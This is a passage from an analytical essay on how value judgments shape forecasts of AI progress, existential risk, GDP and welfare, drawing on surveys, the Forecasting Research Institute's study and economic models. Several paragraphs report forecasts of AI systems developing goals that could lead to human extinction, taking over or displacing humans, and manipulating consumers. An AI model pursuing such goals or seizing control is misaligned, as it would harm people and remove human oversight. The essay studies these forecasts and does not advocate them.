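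Both questions also contain an evaluative word, "better". Suppose a machine surgeon loses fewer patients than human surgeons but explains operations badly. People who care only about survival will say it does the job better, but people who also care about understanding their treatment may disagree. The researchers surveyed were told to ignore aspects of work where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. A researcher who ignores a nurse's human company for this reason will give an earlier date than one who thinks it is part of good nursing. This is a difference in values, though it probably affected the dates much less than the order of the questions did.

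### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied how researchers gave their answers. Half estimated the probability that AI would reach a milestone within a fixed time, usually 10, 20 or 50 years. The others estimated the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years and the second group's after 17. That 17-year gap is larger than the 10 to 15 years Sarma and colleagues give for such effects. The gap is a bias, because both groups were asked about the same event with the same definition.

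Wording can have a much larger effect on small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower if the question included examples of the odds of other rare events. Organisers' values can therefore influence the result through respondents' bias, since an organiser could leave out the examples to get a frightening number or include them to get a reassuring one. Organisers can guard against this by assigning different wordings at random and publishing all the results, as Grace and colleagues did for many of their questions.

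The survey's dates have now passed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared earlier forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

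In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. This is the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, previously the member who expected the fastest progress, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group changed its mind mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly due to AI.

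The difference between 2047 and 2027 therefore reflects both three years of evidence and a change of question. An AI system could do all of a company's AI research before any machine could wire a house.

### Good and bad outcomes

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes 5%, and the average was 9%. Most researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

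These answers combine beliefs about what will happen with judgments about what is good. Suppose two researchers agree on the following probabilities:

- 5% for human extinction
- 25% for a future in which a small group controls AI and everyone else is rich but powerless
- 70% for a future in which AI makes everyone richer and democracy survives

Asking for the probability of "good outcomes" clearly brings in a value. Suppose two researchers make the same forecasts of what will happen, but the first thinks it is good for people to be rich and powerless and the second thinks it is bad. The first will give good outcomes 95% and the second 70%. If people do end up rich and powerless, nobody will be able to score these answers without deciding whether that future is good.

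The example of extinction leaves less room for this at the bottom of the scale. In the survey, 38% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. The similarity suggests most researchers had something like extinction in mind when they answered the first question.

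The highest figure came from a question about catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control AI. A broader question about catastrophes from AI advances of any kind produced 47%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so any real difference is a bias, perhaps because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. But different researchers answered the two questions, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

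The question about good and bad outcomes also concerns effects on humanity and leaves out what happens to AI systems, so the organisers rather than the respondents decided whose welfare counts. Hanson rated a future in which emulated minds flourish and biological humans die out at 4.9 out of 10, only 0.1 below the same future with humans in it. On the survey's scale, he would apparently have to call the future without humans extremely bad, because human extinction is the example given for that rating.

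Another question mixes facts and values less obviously. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether respondents rated a scenario as concerning because it seemed especially likely, especially disastrous, or both. Kokotajlo's ranking of the dangers of superintelligence has the same problem.

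Organisers can avoid this by asking about facts and values separately. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about "digital minds", which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 50% chance that people would create one by 2050. A separate question asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, and opinions were mixed. Readers can use the first answer without accepting anyone's view on the second. The definition is fairly neutral, since someone can predict that computers will have experiences without welcoming or dreading it. However, nobody knows how to detect subjective experience in a computer, so people may never agree on how to score the forecasts.

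### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute used exact numbers to define an existential catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 who disagreed about the danger from AI. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The journal Risk Analysis published a version of the study in 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates".

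The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant that at least one of the following had to happen:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- The world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.
- The human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.

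The sceptics' median probability went from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Wording cannot explain this gap, because both groups used the same definition. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These are all factual questions. People with different ideas of what makes a future catastrophic could therefore discover that they disagreed about facts, which is good evidence for operational definitions. Values may still have influenced the numbers, though, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether motivated thinking affected what people believed.

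Precise numbers do not always make a forecast easy to check, though. The world economy produced about $100 trillion in 2022, so the second condition requires a fall of about 99%. Anyone alive in 2101 could see whether this had happened, but they would have to wait a million years to find out whether it was permanent.

The definition also leaves out many futures that people fear. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader estimated that the definition covered about a quarter of the AI-caused existential catastrophes they expected. This reader thought AI systems might take over, make the economy grow rapidly and keep plenty of humans alive. If the estimate is right, someone who gives a 10% chance to catastrophe as the institute defines it should give about 40% to existential catastrophe in the broader sense.

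The Forecasting Research Institute replied that it had wanted to include "unrecoverable dystopia" and the loss of humanity's long-term potential but struggled to find good criteria for them. Its concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough. So it chose the threshold mostly for practical reasons, not because it thought life under AI rule would be fine. The name is more misleading than the numbers, because readers who see that the sceptics gave "existential catastrophe" a 0.12% chance may assume that this includes permanent dictatorship. "Extinction or permanent collapse" would have been clearer and just as easy to forecast.

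The names of the groups were also loaded. One sceptic put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because they too were concerned about AI, though they thought extinction by 2100 was much less likely. Another said sceptics would consider a 1% risk high. A label such as "lower-probability group" would have described the difference without suggesting that its members didn't care.

### Wider outcomes and longer periods

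The institute also asked about less extreme outcomes, such as more than 60% of humans dying within five years. Another set of questions covered extinction, AI halving the population, and AI causing average well-being to fall below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 points |
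| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 points |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any of the wider set in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

The ratio shrinks with each row, but the difference in percentage points rises before it falls. So whether the groups agree more about the wider outcomes before 2100 depends on how we measure disagreement. A government that multiplies probability by harm to decide how much to spend on prevention should look at the difference, and by that measure the groups disagree more about the wider outcomes.

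The two groups come much closer over 1,000 years because they expect the danger at different times. The sceptics gave the wider set a 20% chance between 2200 and 3023, while the concerned group gave it 1%. The risk by 2100 and the risk over 1,000 years are different questions, so the institute was right to report both. Choosing which to emphasise can still involve a value, because people who care mainly about those alive today will want to know what happens by 2100. Those who give distant generations equal weight have more reason to look at the longer period, in which even the sceptics see a large risk.

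To cover an AI takeover, the institute asked when AI would have displaced humans as the main influence on the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". The wording does not imply that displacement is bad, and some participants did not think it would be. But it also covers humans choosing to defer to AI advisers that serve them well, as the institute acknowledged when the same reader asked. The neutral wording therefore puts futures that people dread in the same category as futures they might welcome.

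### Letting a panel decide

When organisers cannot find a suitable number to settle a question, they can let a panel decide. One question in the study defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and counted it as having arrived if more than 60% of a panel of American economists agreed that it had. Both groups in the study gave about a 90% chance that this would happen by 2100. Forecasters answering such a question have to predict what the economists will say, which is a factual matter even if the economists rely on values when they answer.

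However, a panel's verdict may not be useful to everyone. Another question was whether, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about a proposed solution to the alignment problem would agree that it should work. Experts chosen by the concerned group would decide the answer. Both groups gave a positive verdict a 5% chance, but it would lower the concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics could predict the verdict as well as anyone, but they did not consider it strong evidence about the danger.

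### Three ways to define AGI

Forecasters define AGI by the value of the work it could do, the tasks it can perform, or its effects on society. OpenAI's charter uses an economic definition. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), definitions of this type require AI to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people and more cheaply. Google DeepMind uses a task-based definition, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Sarma and colleagues distinguish AI's technical capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society. Some forecasters treat that transformation as the real target, as in the question about AI displacing humans.

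Suppose that in 2030 an AI system can match people at 95% of paid tasks but costs three times as much, so few organisations use it. Then its price falls by 70%, which makes it 10% cheaper than people.

| Definition | Has AGI arrived at the high price? | Has it arrived at the low price? |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Yes | Yes |
| Economic value | No | Yes |
| Effect on society | No | Only when enough organisations use it |

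Three forecasters could give three different dates for AGI and all be correct, because they are answering different questions. The example also illustrates the criticism, reported in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, that economic value is not a cognitive ability. The price cut makes the system AGI under the economic definition without changing what it can do.

Values can affect how people fill in the details of a forecasting question. Imagine an economy with 10 million carers who earn $20,000 each and 1 million lawyers who earn $200,000 each. If AI can do the lawyers' work but not the carers', it can do 50% of all work measured by pay, but only 9% measured by the number of workers. Neither measure counts people who look after their own parents without pay. A forecaster who wants to predict income tax revenue has a factual reason to use pay. But supporters of economic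 definitions also argue that these definitions measure "the thing society actually cares about". That is a value judgment, which someone who cares more about unpaid care could reject.

A cognitive definition of AGI doesn't refer to wages, but someone still has to choose which abilities count. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) lists tasks that test abilities common among well-educated people, and leaves out physical skills and economically valuable specialised knowledge. The stated aim is to measure the mind, which is reasonable, but a definition for planning elder care would probably include the ability to lift someone out of bed.

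Because of choices like these, *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) warns against "presuming value-neutrality", or treating a technical goal as if it had no social or ethical assumptions behind it. The warning is fair when applied to researchers who present one definition as the only objective one, but less so when applied to a forecaster who states a definition and predicts when AI will meet it.

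One reported definition suggests that a threshold does not have to imply the same approval as the word it replaces. *Pathways to AGI* cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by $100 billion in profit. The companies presumably chose this because of their own interests, but someone who hates both could still forecast the profit. A system that made the money from addictive videos would count as much as one that made it by curing diseases. Profit is a poor definition of general intelligence, partly because it is unclear how much of it the AI itself would have to generate.

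Even without the word AGI, the choice of threshold can change how fast people seem to expect progress to be. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports a survey in which 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Both answers can be reasonable, because a system that makes one great discovery may still be unable to run a restaurant. But a company that wanted to show that the public expects rapid progress would have a reason to quote the first figure. Deciding whether a discovery is "Nobel-level" also requires a judgment about its importance, which workers don't have to make when they estimate how much of their work AI could do.

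### Scoring "AGI 2027"

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the latest *State of AI Report*. The last of its nine predictions for the next 12 months is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that Benaich did not define AGI. Benaich does score his own predictions every year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

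Lee compares this with a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In spring 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, but its definition is strict, requiring AI to outperform top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect their superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but that milestone covers only AI research. Some of the 23-year gap comes from the difference in definitions. The AI Futures Project also had six more months of evidence and assumes that nobody slows AI down, and the two groups may simply disagree.

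News reports can add a further difference by describing what may happen rather than how likely it is. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates the difference with a die that has a star on one side you know about and might have stars on three others. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, but 4/6 if asked whether one could. Similarly, a panel member whose median is 2050 could accept that superintelligence may arrive in 2027 without changing any probabilities.

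If AI systems can do all of a leading company's AI research by the end of 2027 but cannot do most other office work, Benaich could count "AGI 2027" as right by the first standard or wrong by the panel's. He would be choosing the definition after seeing which one made his forecast look better.

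## Do measures of growth and welfare carry values?

Economists who forecast the effects of AI usually predict gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. GDP includes a loaf of bread but doesn't count the baker's flour separately. A forecast that American GDP will be 40% higher in 2035 than in 2025 is a positive statement. Once statisticians publish the figure, people can check the forecast equally well whether or not they welcome economic growth.

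A forecast that Americans will be 40% better off is what Alexandrova calls a mixed claim, because it depends on judgments about what makes a life go well and how one person's gains compare with another's losses. People easily confuse it with a forecast of GDP growth, because richer people can usually buy more of what they want. But AI could make GDP and well-being diverge.

### What GDP counts and omits

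GDP leaves out most things that nobody sells, such as free time. It includes a nanny's wage but not the value of a parent doing the same work unpaid. It also doesn't subtract damage to the environment. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because economic activity is hard to separate from its environmental impact.

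GDP includes some spending that only protects people from harm. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek gave the example of hiring more security guards because crime has risen. Similarly, if AI makes fraud easier and households pay $5 billion for protection, the $5 billion counts towards GDP, although the households are at best as safe as before.

GDP can also miss benefits. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reports an argument by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz that national accounts may understate AI's contribution when it improves quality or saves time. Suppose a lawyer uses AI to draft a contract in one hour instead of three, and bills for one hour. If statisticians measure legal prices by the hourly rate, they will record a two-thirds fall in output, although the client has the same contract.

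Statisticians decide what to include in GDP partly by convention. They add an estimate of the rent that homeowners would pay as tenants, so that GDP doesn't fall when a tenant buys the house, but they leave out unpaid cooking and childcare. Marilyn Waring argued in *If Women Counted* (1988) that this omission made women's work invisible to governments. A forecaster can accept Waring's criticism and still predict the official figure.

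### Two goods at two sets of prices

Even measuring production requires adding up unlike things, which economists do using prices. In an economy that produced only AI services and housing, for example, they would use the price of each to combine the two into one total.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | 100 units at $1 | 10,000 units at $0.01 |
| Housing | 100 units at $1 | 100 units at $2 |
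| Total output at the old prices | $200 | $10,100 |
| Total output at the new prices | $201 | $300 |

Real output (output adjusted for price changes) rises 50.5-fold at the old prices and about 1.5-fold at the new ones. Both calculations are correct. At the old prices, each of the 9,900 extra units of AI services counts as $1, although people buy so many only because each costs a cent. At the new prices, each extra unit counts as a cent, although buyers would have paid nearly a dollar for the first few.

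If people would spend $100 on AI services at any price, as they do both before and after the price change, the most they would have paid for the extra units is $100 × ln 100, or about $460. Those units are worth $9,900 at the old prices and $99 at the new ones.

American statisticians take the geometric mean of the two growth rates, which here gives about 8.7-fold growth. They also update the prices regularly and link the results, so measured growth depends on which prices change first. With continuous updating, growth would be 10-fold if AI services became cheap before housing became expensive, and 4.6-fold if housing became expensive first.

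Choosing between these methods is a matter of convention and doesn't require deciding what is good for people, though there are some epistemic reasons to prefer recent prices, which reflect what people buy now. An ethical question arises when someone uses the result to describe living standards: how much should each person count? No choice of base year settles this. For example, a person who spends everything on rent can now afford half as much housing, while a person who spends everything on AI services can afford 100 times as much.

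The example also helps assess an opinion article in Gulf Times. *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* argues that a wonder drug giving everyone 100 years of perfect health would count for almost nothing in global GDP, because automated factories would make it so cheaply. The argument is right about the drug's share of spending. In the example, AI services fall from half of spending to a third while their quantity rises 100-fold. The argument is less convincing about growth over the whole period, since statisticians who update prices regularly would record 4.6-fold to 10-fold growth there. They would miss much more if the drug were already cheap when it first went on sale, because they would have no earlier, higher price for comparison.

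### Ten people and four averages

Suppose ten people each have an income of 10. AI raises one person's income to 100, and the other nine incomes fall to 9 each.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 18.1 | +81% |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 11.45 | +14.5% |
| Harmonic mean | 10 | 9.9 | −1% |
| Median | 10 | 9 | −10% |

GDP per head behaves like the mean, which gives a unit of income the same weight whoever receives it. The geometric mean gives equal percentage changes equal weight, so one person's tenfold gain outweighs nine losses of 10%. The harmonic mean gives still more weight to people with low incomes. The median does not depend on how much the richest person gains, and would still be 9 if that person had lost everything.

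All four are facts about the ten incomes, and a forecaster can predict any of them without making a value judgment. Someone who uses one to decide whether the group is better off makes an ethical choice. Robbins would object even to using the mean this way, because doing so assumes that a unit of income does as much good for one person as for another.

The economist Nicholas Kaldor suggested a way around this in 1939. The winner could give each of the others 1 unit and still have 91, so everyone would be at least as well off as before. Kaldor thought economists could count such a change as an improvement in production whether or not the winner pays. Whether the winner *could* pay is a factual question. But if the winner doesn't pay, nine people are poorer, and an economist who calls this an improvement for the group has made a value judgment.

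*GAGI* (2026) proposes adjusting GDP per head for inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. The simplest such adjustment multiplies mean income by one minus the coefficient. Here the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.45, so adjusted income falls to 9.9. If we halved the coefficient before subtracting it, adjusted income would instead rise to 14. We can calculate the coefficient from incomes alone, but the size of the adjustment depends on how bad we think inequality is.

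### What a chatbot is worth to its users

Many people pay nothing for AI chatbots, so some economists measure consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used choice experiments to estimate how much American adults would want to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 and the median was $11.40. With 115 million users, the mean implies a total of $172 billion a year, far more than AI companies earned from generative AI in the United States.

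The mean is much higher than the median because a few people value chatbots very highly. In earlier results that Collis presented, about 44% of users would have given up AI tools for $1, while 12% would have kept them even if offered $400. A writer could fairly summarize the 2026 figures as "the average user gains about $1,500 a year" or "the typical user gains less than $140 a year", but the two summaries give very different impressions of how widely people benefit.

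Adding up dollars also gives more weight to richer people. Someone who earns $200,000 might want $100 to give up a chatbot, while someone who earns $20,000 might want $20. The first answer counts five times as much in the total, although the second person wants twice as large a share of their income.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's July 2026 update, *What is generative AI worth?*, describes the surplus as "substantial and rapidly growing welfare gains". The experiments measure what people choose, and calling the result "welfare" adds the judgment that getting what they choose is good for them. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, doubts that this will always be true, because AI systems can satisfy wants that they helped to create. Someone might refuse $400 to give up an AI companion for a month even though the companion makes them lonelier.

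### Acemoglu on harmful tasks

People may also want a product only because everyone else uses it. The economist Daron Acemoglu relied on this possibility to argue that AI could raise GDP while making people worse off.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) first estimates how much AI will save on existing tasks. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the steps from a 2024 draft. AI could affect about 20% of US tasks, and companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation would save 27% of labour costs on these tasks, or about 15.4% of total costs, since labour accounts for a little over half. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives 0.71%, Acemoglu's upper limit for the ten-year gain in total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital).

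Acemoglu then considers new tasks that make money by harming people, such as manipulating consumers online. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, he calculates that these tasks might raise GDP by 2% but lower welfare by 0.72%.

The calculation draws on a social media experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. College students wanted an average of about $53 to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed, but they would have paid about $19 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. So each $53 of apparent value came with $19 of harm, or about 36%. Applying that share to the 2% gives 0.72%.

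If the productivity gain raised welfare by 0.71%, a harm of 0.72% would cancel it out. GDP would be about 2.7% higher, but people would be no better off. Acemoglu left both this harm and any benefit from useful new tasks out of his overall estimate, so the 0.72% illustrates what could happen and isn't part of his main forecast.

Critics mostly attacked the factual assumptions. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also titled *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), objects that Acemoglu gives no empirical argument that most new AI goods would be bad for welfare. It suggests that people may use AI image generators because they enjoy them, not only because their friends use them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* adds that he has no evidence that AI will do the same kind of harm as social media, or that harmful new tasks will outweigh good ones.

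These are fair objections to the size of the estimate. If useful new tasks brought 36 cents of benefit for each dollar of revenue, harmful tasks would have to earn more than half of the new revenue to lower welfare overall, and nobody has shown that they will. But the critics don't refute the claim that GDP and welfare can move in opposite directions, and the students' answers suggest that a product can make money even if most of its users wish it didn't exist.

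Acemoglu's measure of harm also depends less on his own values than the phrase "harmful tasks" suggests, because it is based on what people would pay to be rid of a product. He still assumes that what people want is a good guide to their welfare, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do when they measure the benefits.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) uses a model to work out how long society should keep using advanced AI. He supposes that the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year, and he calls the risk figures "completely made up". Changing a single number in the model changes the recommendation, even though the forecast stays the same.

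The answer depends on a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each level of consumption is for a person. Its curvature, γ (gamma), determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility has an upper limit.

Suppose someone with an income of 100 is offered a coin toss that would cut it to 50 if they lost. With γ at 1, they should accept if winning would raise their income above 200, but with γ at 2, they should refuse however large the prize.

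In Jones's model, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than a year's consumption multiplied by the growth rate and divided by the annual risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the threshold is 10 times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is now worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's consumption of $40,000. That multiple rises as people get richer, and under the model society should stop using AI when it reaches 10.

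- If γ is 1, the multiple is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's level.
- If γ is 2, the multiple is 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's level.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of using the AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Consumption at the end, compared with today | 55 times | 1.57 times | 1.27 times |
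| Total risk of extinction accepted | 33% | 4% | 2% |

Two people could therefore agree completely about growth and risk, yet one would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction while the other would stop within five years. The forecast also matters. If the annual risk is 2%, the multiple at which society should stop falls to 5. The current value is already higher, so society should stop immediately under any of the three values of γ.

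In a second model, society decides whether to accept the whole risk at once. If AI made consumption infinite, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 7.1% when γ is 2. When γ is 1, which makes utility logarithmic, it should accept any risk short of certainty. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that many economists use values above 1. His discomfort is a moral reason to reject the logarithmic function as a guide to policy, but it is not evidence of how fast AI will make the economy grow.

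The acceptable risk also depends on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, it is 4.9%, but it rises to 29% if AI also halves the death rate, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

Economists can estimate γ by studying how people gamble or insure themselves, and the result is a fact about those people. Using it to decide about extinction requires several value judgments. One is that attitudes to losing money are a good guide to how bad the end of humanity would be. Another is that a 10% chance of extinction is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones's model assumes this, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree. Jones expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to gamble for higher living standards, but both would face the same risk of extinction, so any decision has to favor some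 people's attitudes over others'.

Readers can mistake the model's recommendation for a prediction. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), says Jones found that people would accept a substantial chance of AI ending humanity. He found that people with logarithmic utility should accept it, given their own preferences, if the made-up figures were right. *The AI Dilemma*, an extension of the model on the Effective Altruism Forum, more carefully explains that "optimal" is shorthand for best for a planner who discounts the future at a stated rate, so readers with other priorities know that the result may not apply to them.

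A utility function can also affect a forecast itself. Cunningham describes GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI that predicts growth of 30% a year by 2035. It assumes that a planner sets investment to maximise a typical household's lifetime utility, and it puts the best level of investment in AI for 2025 at about $25 trillion. Companies and governments invested far less. Modellers can use a planner to simplify a prediction without believing that anyone should maximise this household's utility, so the mismatch is a factual problem with the model. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he didn't personally predict 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

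### Whose welfare counts

Any measure of welfare covers a particular group of people. American GDP per head covers people in the United States, so it could rise while AI takes work from call centres in the Philippines. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that AI may concentrate profits in the richest countries and close off ways that poorer countries grew in the 20th century. A forecaster can predict both effects, but "AI will make people better off" may be true of Americans but not of the world as a whole.

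Deciding how to count future people is harder. In one of Jones's examples, AI doubles lifespans while the number of births each year stays the same, so the population eventually doubles. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being, and cares about distant generations as much as this one, should accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to achieve this, but someone who cares only about average well-being at any given time should accept no risk, because the average doesn't change.

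AI systems might also have welfare. Caviola and Saad asked their experts to assume that a machine-learning system becomes the first digital mind by 2040. The median estimates suggest that within five years, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. The experts disagreed on whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good. Some thought developers would design digital minds to be happy, while others worried about suffering during training.

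Suppose that AI makes 8 billion people better off by 1 unit each, and that digital minds with the capacity of a billion humans suffer 10 billion units of harm in total. If only humans count, welfare rises by 8 billion units. If digital minds count equally, it falls by 2 billion, and if they count half as much, it rises by 3 billion. GDP would be the same in each case, because it would include what the digital minds produced, like the output of Hanson's ems, but not their suffering.

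Whether a computer system can suffer is a very hard factual question, but whether its suffering matters as much as a person's is a moral one. Survey organisers can influence the answer to the moral question by how they define the group of systems being considered. Caviola and Saad told participants to ignore systems with much less capacity for welfare than a human, because beliefs about huge populations of such systems vary so much. This made the survey easier to interpret, but a trillion systems with a thousandth of a human's capacity would together have as much capacity as a billion humans.

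Ruan limits a theory of value to humans and the planet for now, and says this limit would need revising if credible evidence emerged that AI systems are sentient. Because the limit is stated, readers who already give some weight to that possibility can see what the theory leaves out.

### Which measures forecasters report

Cunningham compared 14 economic forecasts of AI published between March 2023 and September 2025. Their estimates of extra annual growth range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Five of the 14 don't discuss employment, and eight don't discuss how much of national income goes to workers. Only Acemoglu's forecast discusses consumer surplus.

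Growth figures alone can be misleading. In a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI automates all work within 20 years. The economy then grows by about 18% a year, doubling roughly every four years, but wages fall by about 85%. People who own enough shares would become rich, while people who depend on their wages would become very poor unless they received some of the gains.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast several measures. Some of the forecasts assumed "rapid progress", in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

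| Measure, United States | Recent figure | Economists' median for 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 55.0% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 80.0% |

Karger and colleagues asked separately which policies people supported. Among economists, 71.8% favoured retraining workers, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a guaranteed job for everyone.

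The paper sometimes claims more than it measures. Karger and colleagues write that small differences in growth can produce "large differences in prosperity", and calculate that GDP in 2050 would be 25% larger with rapid progress than in the economists' main forecast. But whether most people would be more prosperous depends on who receives the extra income.

### Whether a panel of measures avoids the choice

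A forecaster who doesn't want to choose one measure can report several and let readers decide how much each one matters. In the example of ten people, a forecaster who predicts all ten incomes lets readers calculate the mean, the median or any other average. Similarly, in Jones's model, a forecaster can report 10% growth and a 1% annual risk and let readers choose γ.

Karger and colleagues' figures show how much a second measure can add. If total wealth grew by 3.5% a year for 25 years and the number of households stayed the same, total wealth would be about 2.4 times as large. The richest 10% would have about 166% more, and the other 90% would have about 64% more, even though their share of the total would be smaller. People can accept all of these numbers and still disagree about whether the outcome is good. Those who care about what households can afford might welcome it, while those who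 worry about the political power of the rich might not.

But someone has to choose what goes on the panel. The main measures in this survey don't include median income, leisure, health or the value of free AI services. Readers can't tell from the table whether the typical household's income would rise or fall. Forecasters can easily add median income, but other gaps take more work. Ruan lists the choices that people should make explicit before measuring how well a society is doing, including who benefits, which parts of life count, over what period, and how to treat inequality and environmental limits. A panel that covered every reasonable choice would be too long for most readers to use.

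People don't always agree on which direction of a measure is better, so a panel may not be able to rank two policies even when one seems to do better on every measure. Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would keep about 10 million people out of the workforce in 2050, and call these "lost jobs". Someone who hopes that AI will free people from work might see the same number as a success, at least if those people had enough to live on. The economists also mentioned that a large exit from the workforce could reduce GDP, so a society that chose more leisure could look worse on two of the four measures.

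Readers may also disagree about whether gains on one measure can make up for losses on another. An index that adds up weighted scores assumes they always can. Ruan thinks no amount of output can offset some losses below a critical threshold. A forecaster can accommodate both views by reporting the measures separately and saying how likely each is to cross the threshold. The threshold still depends on what people think nobody should have to go without.

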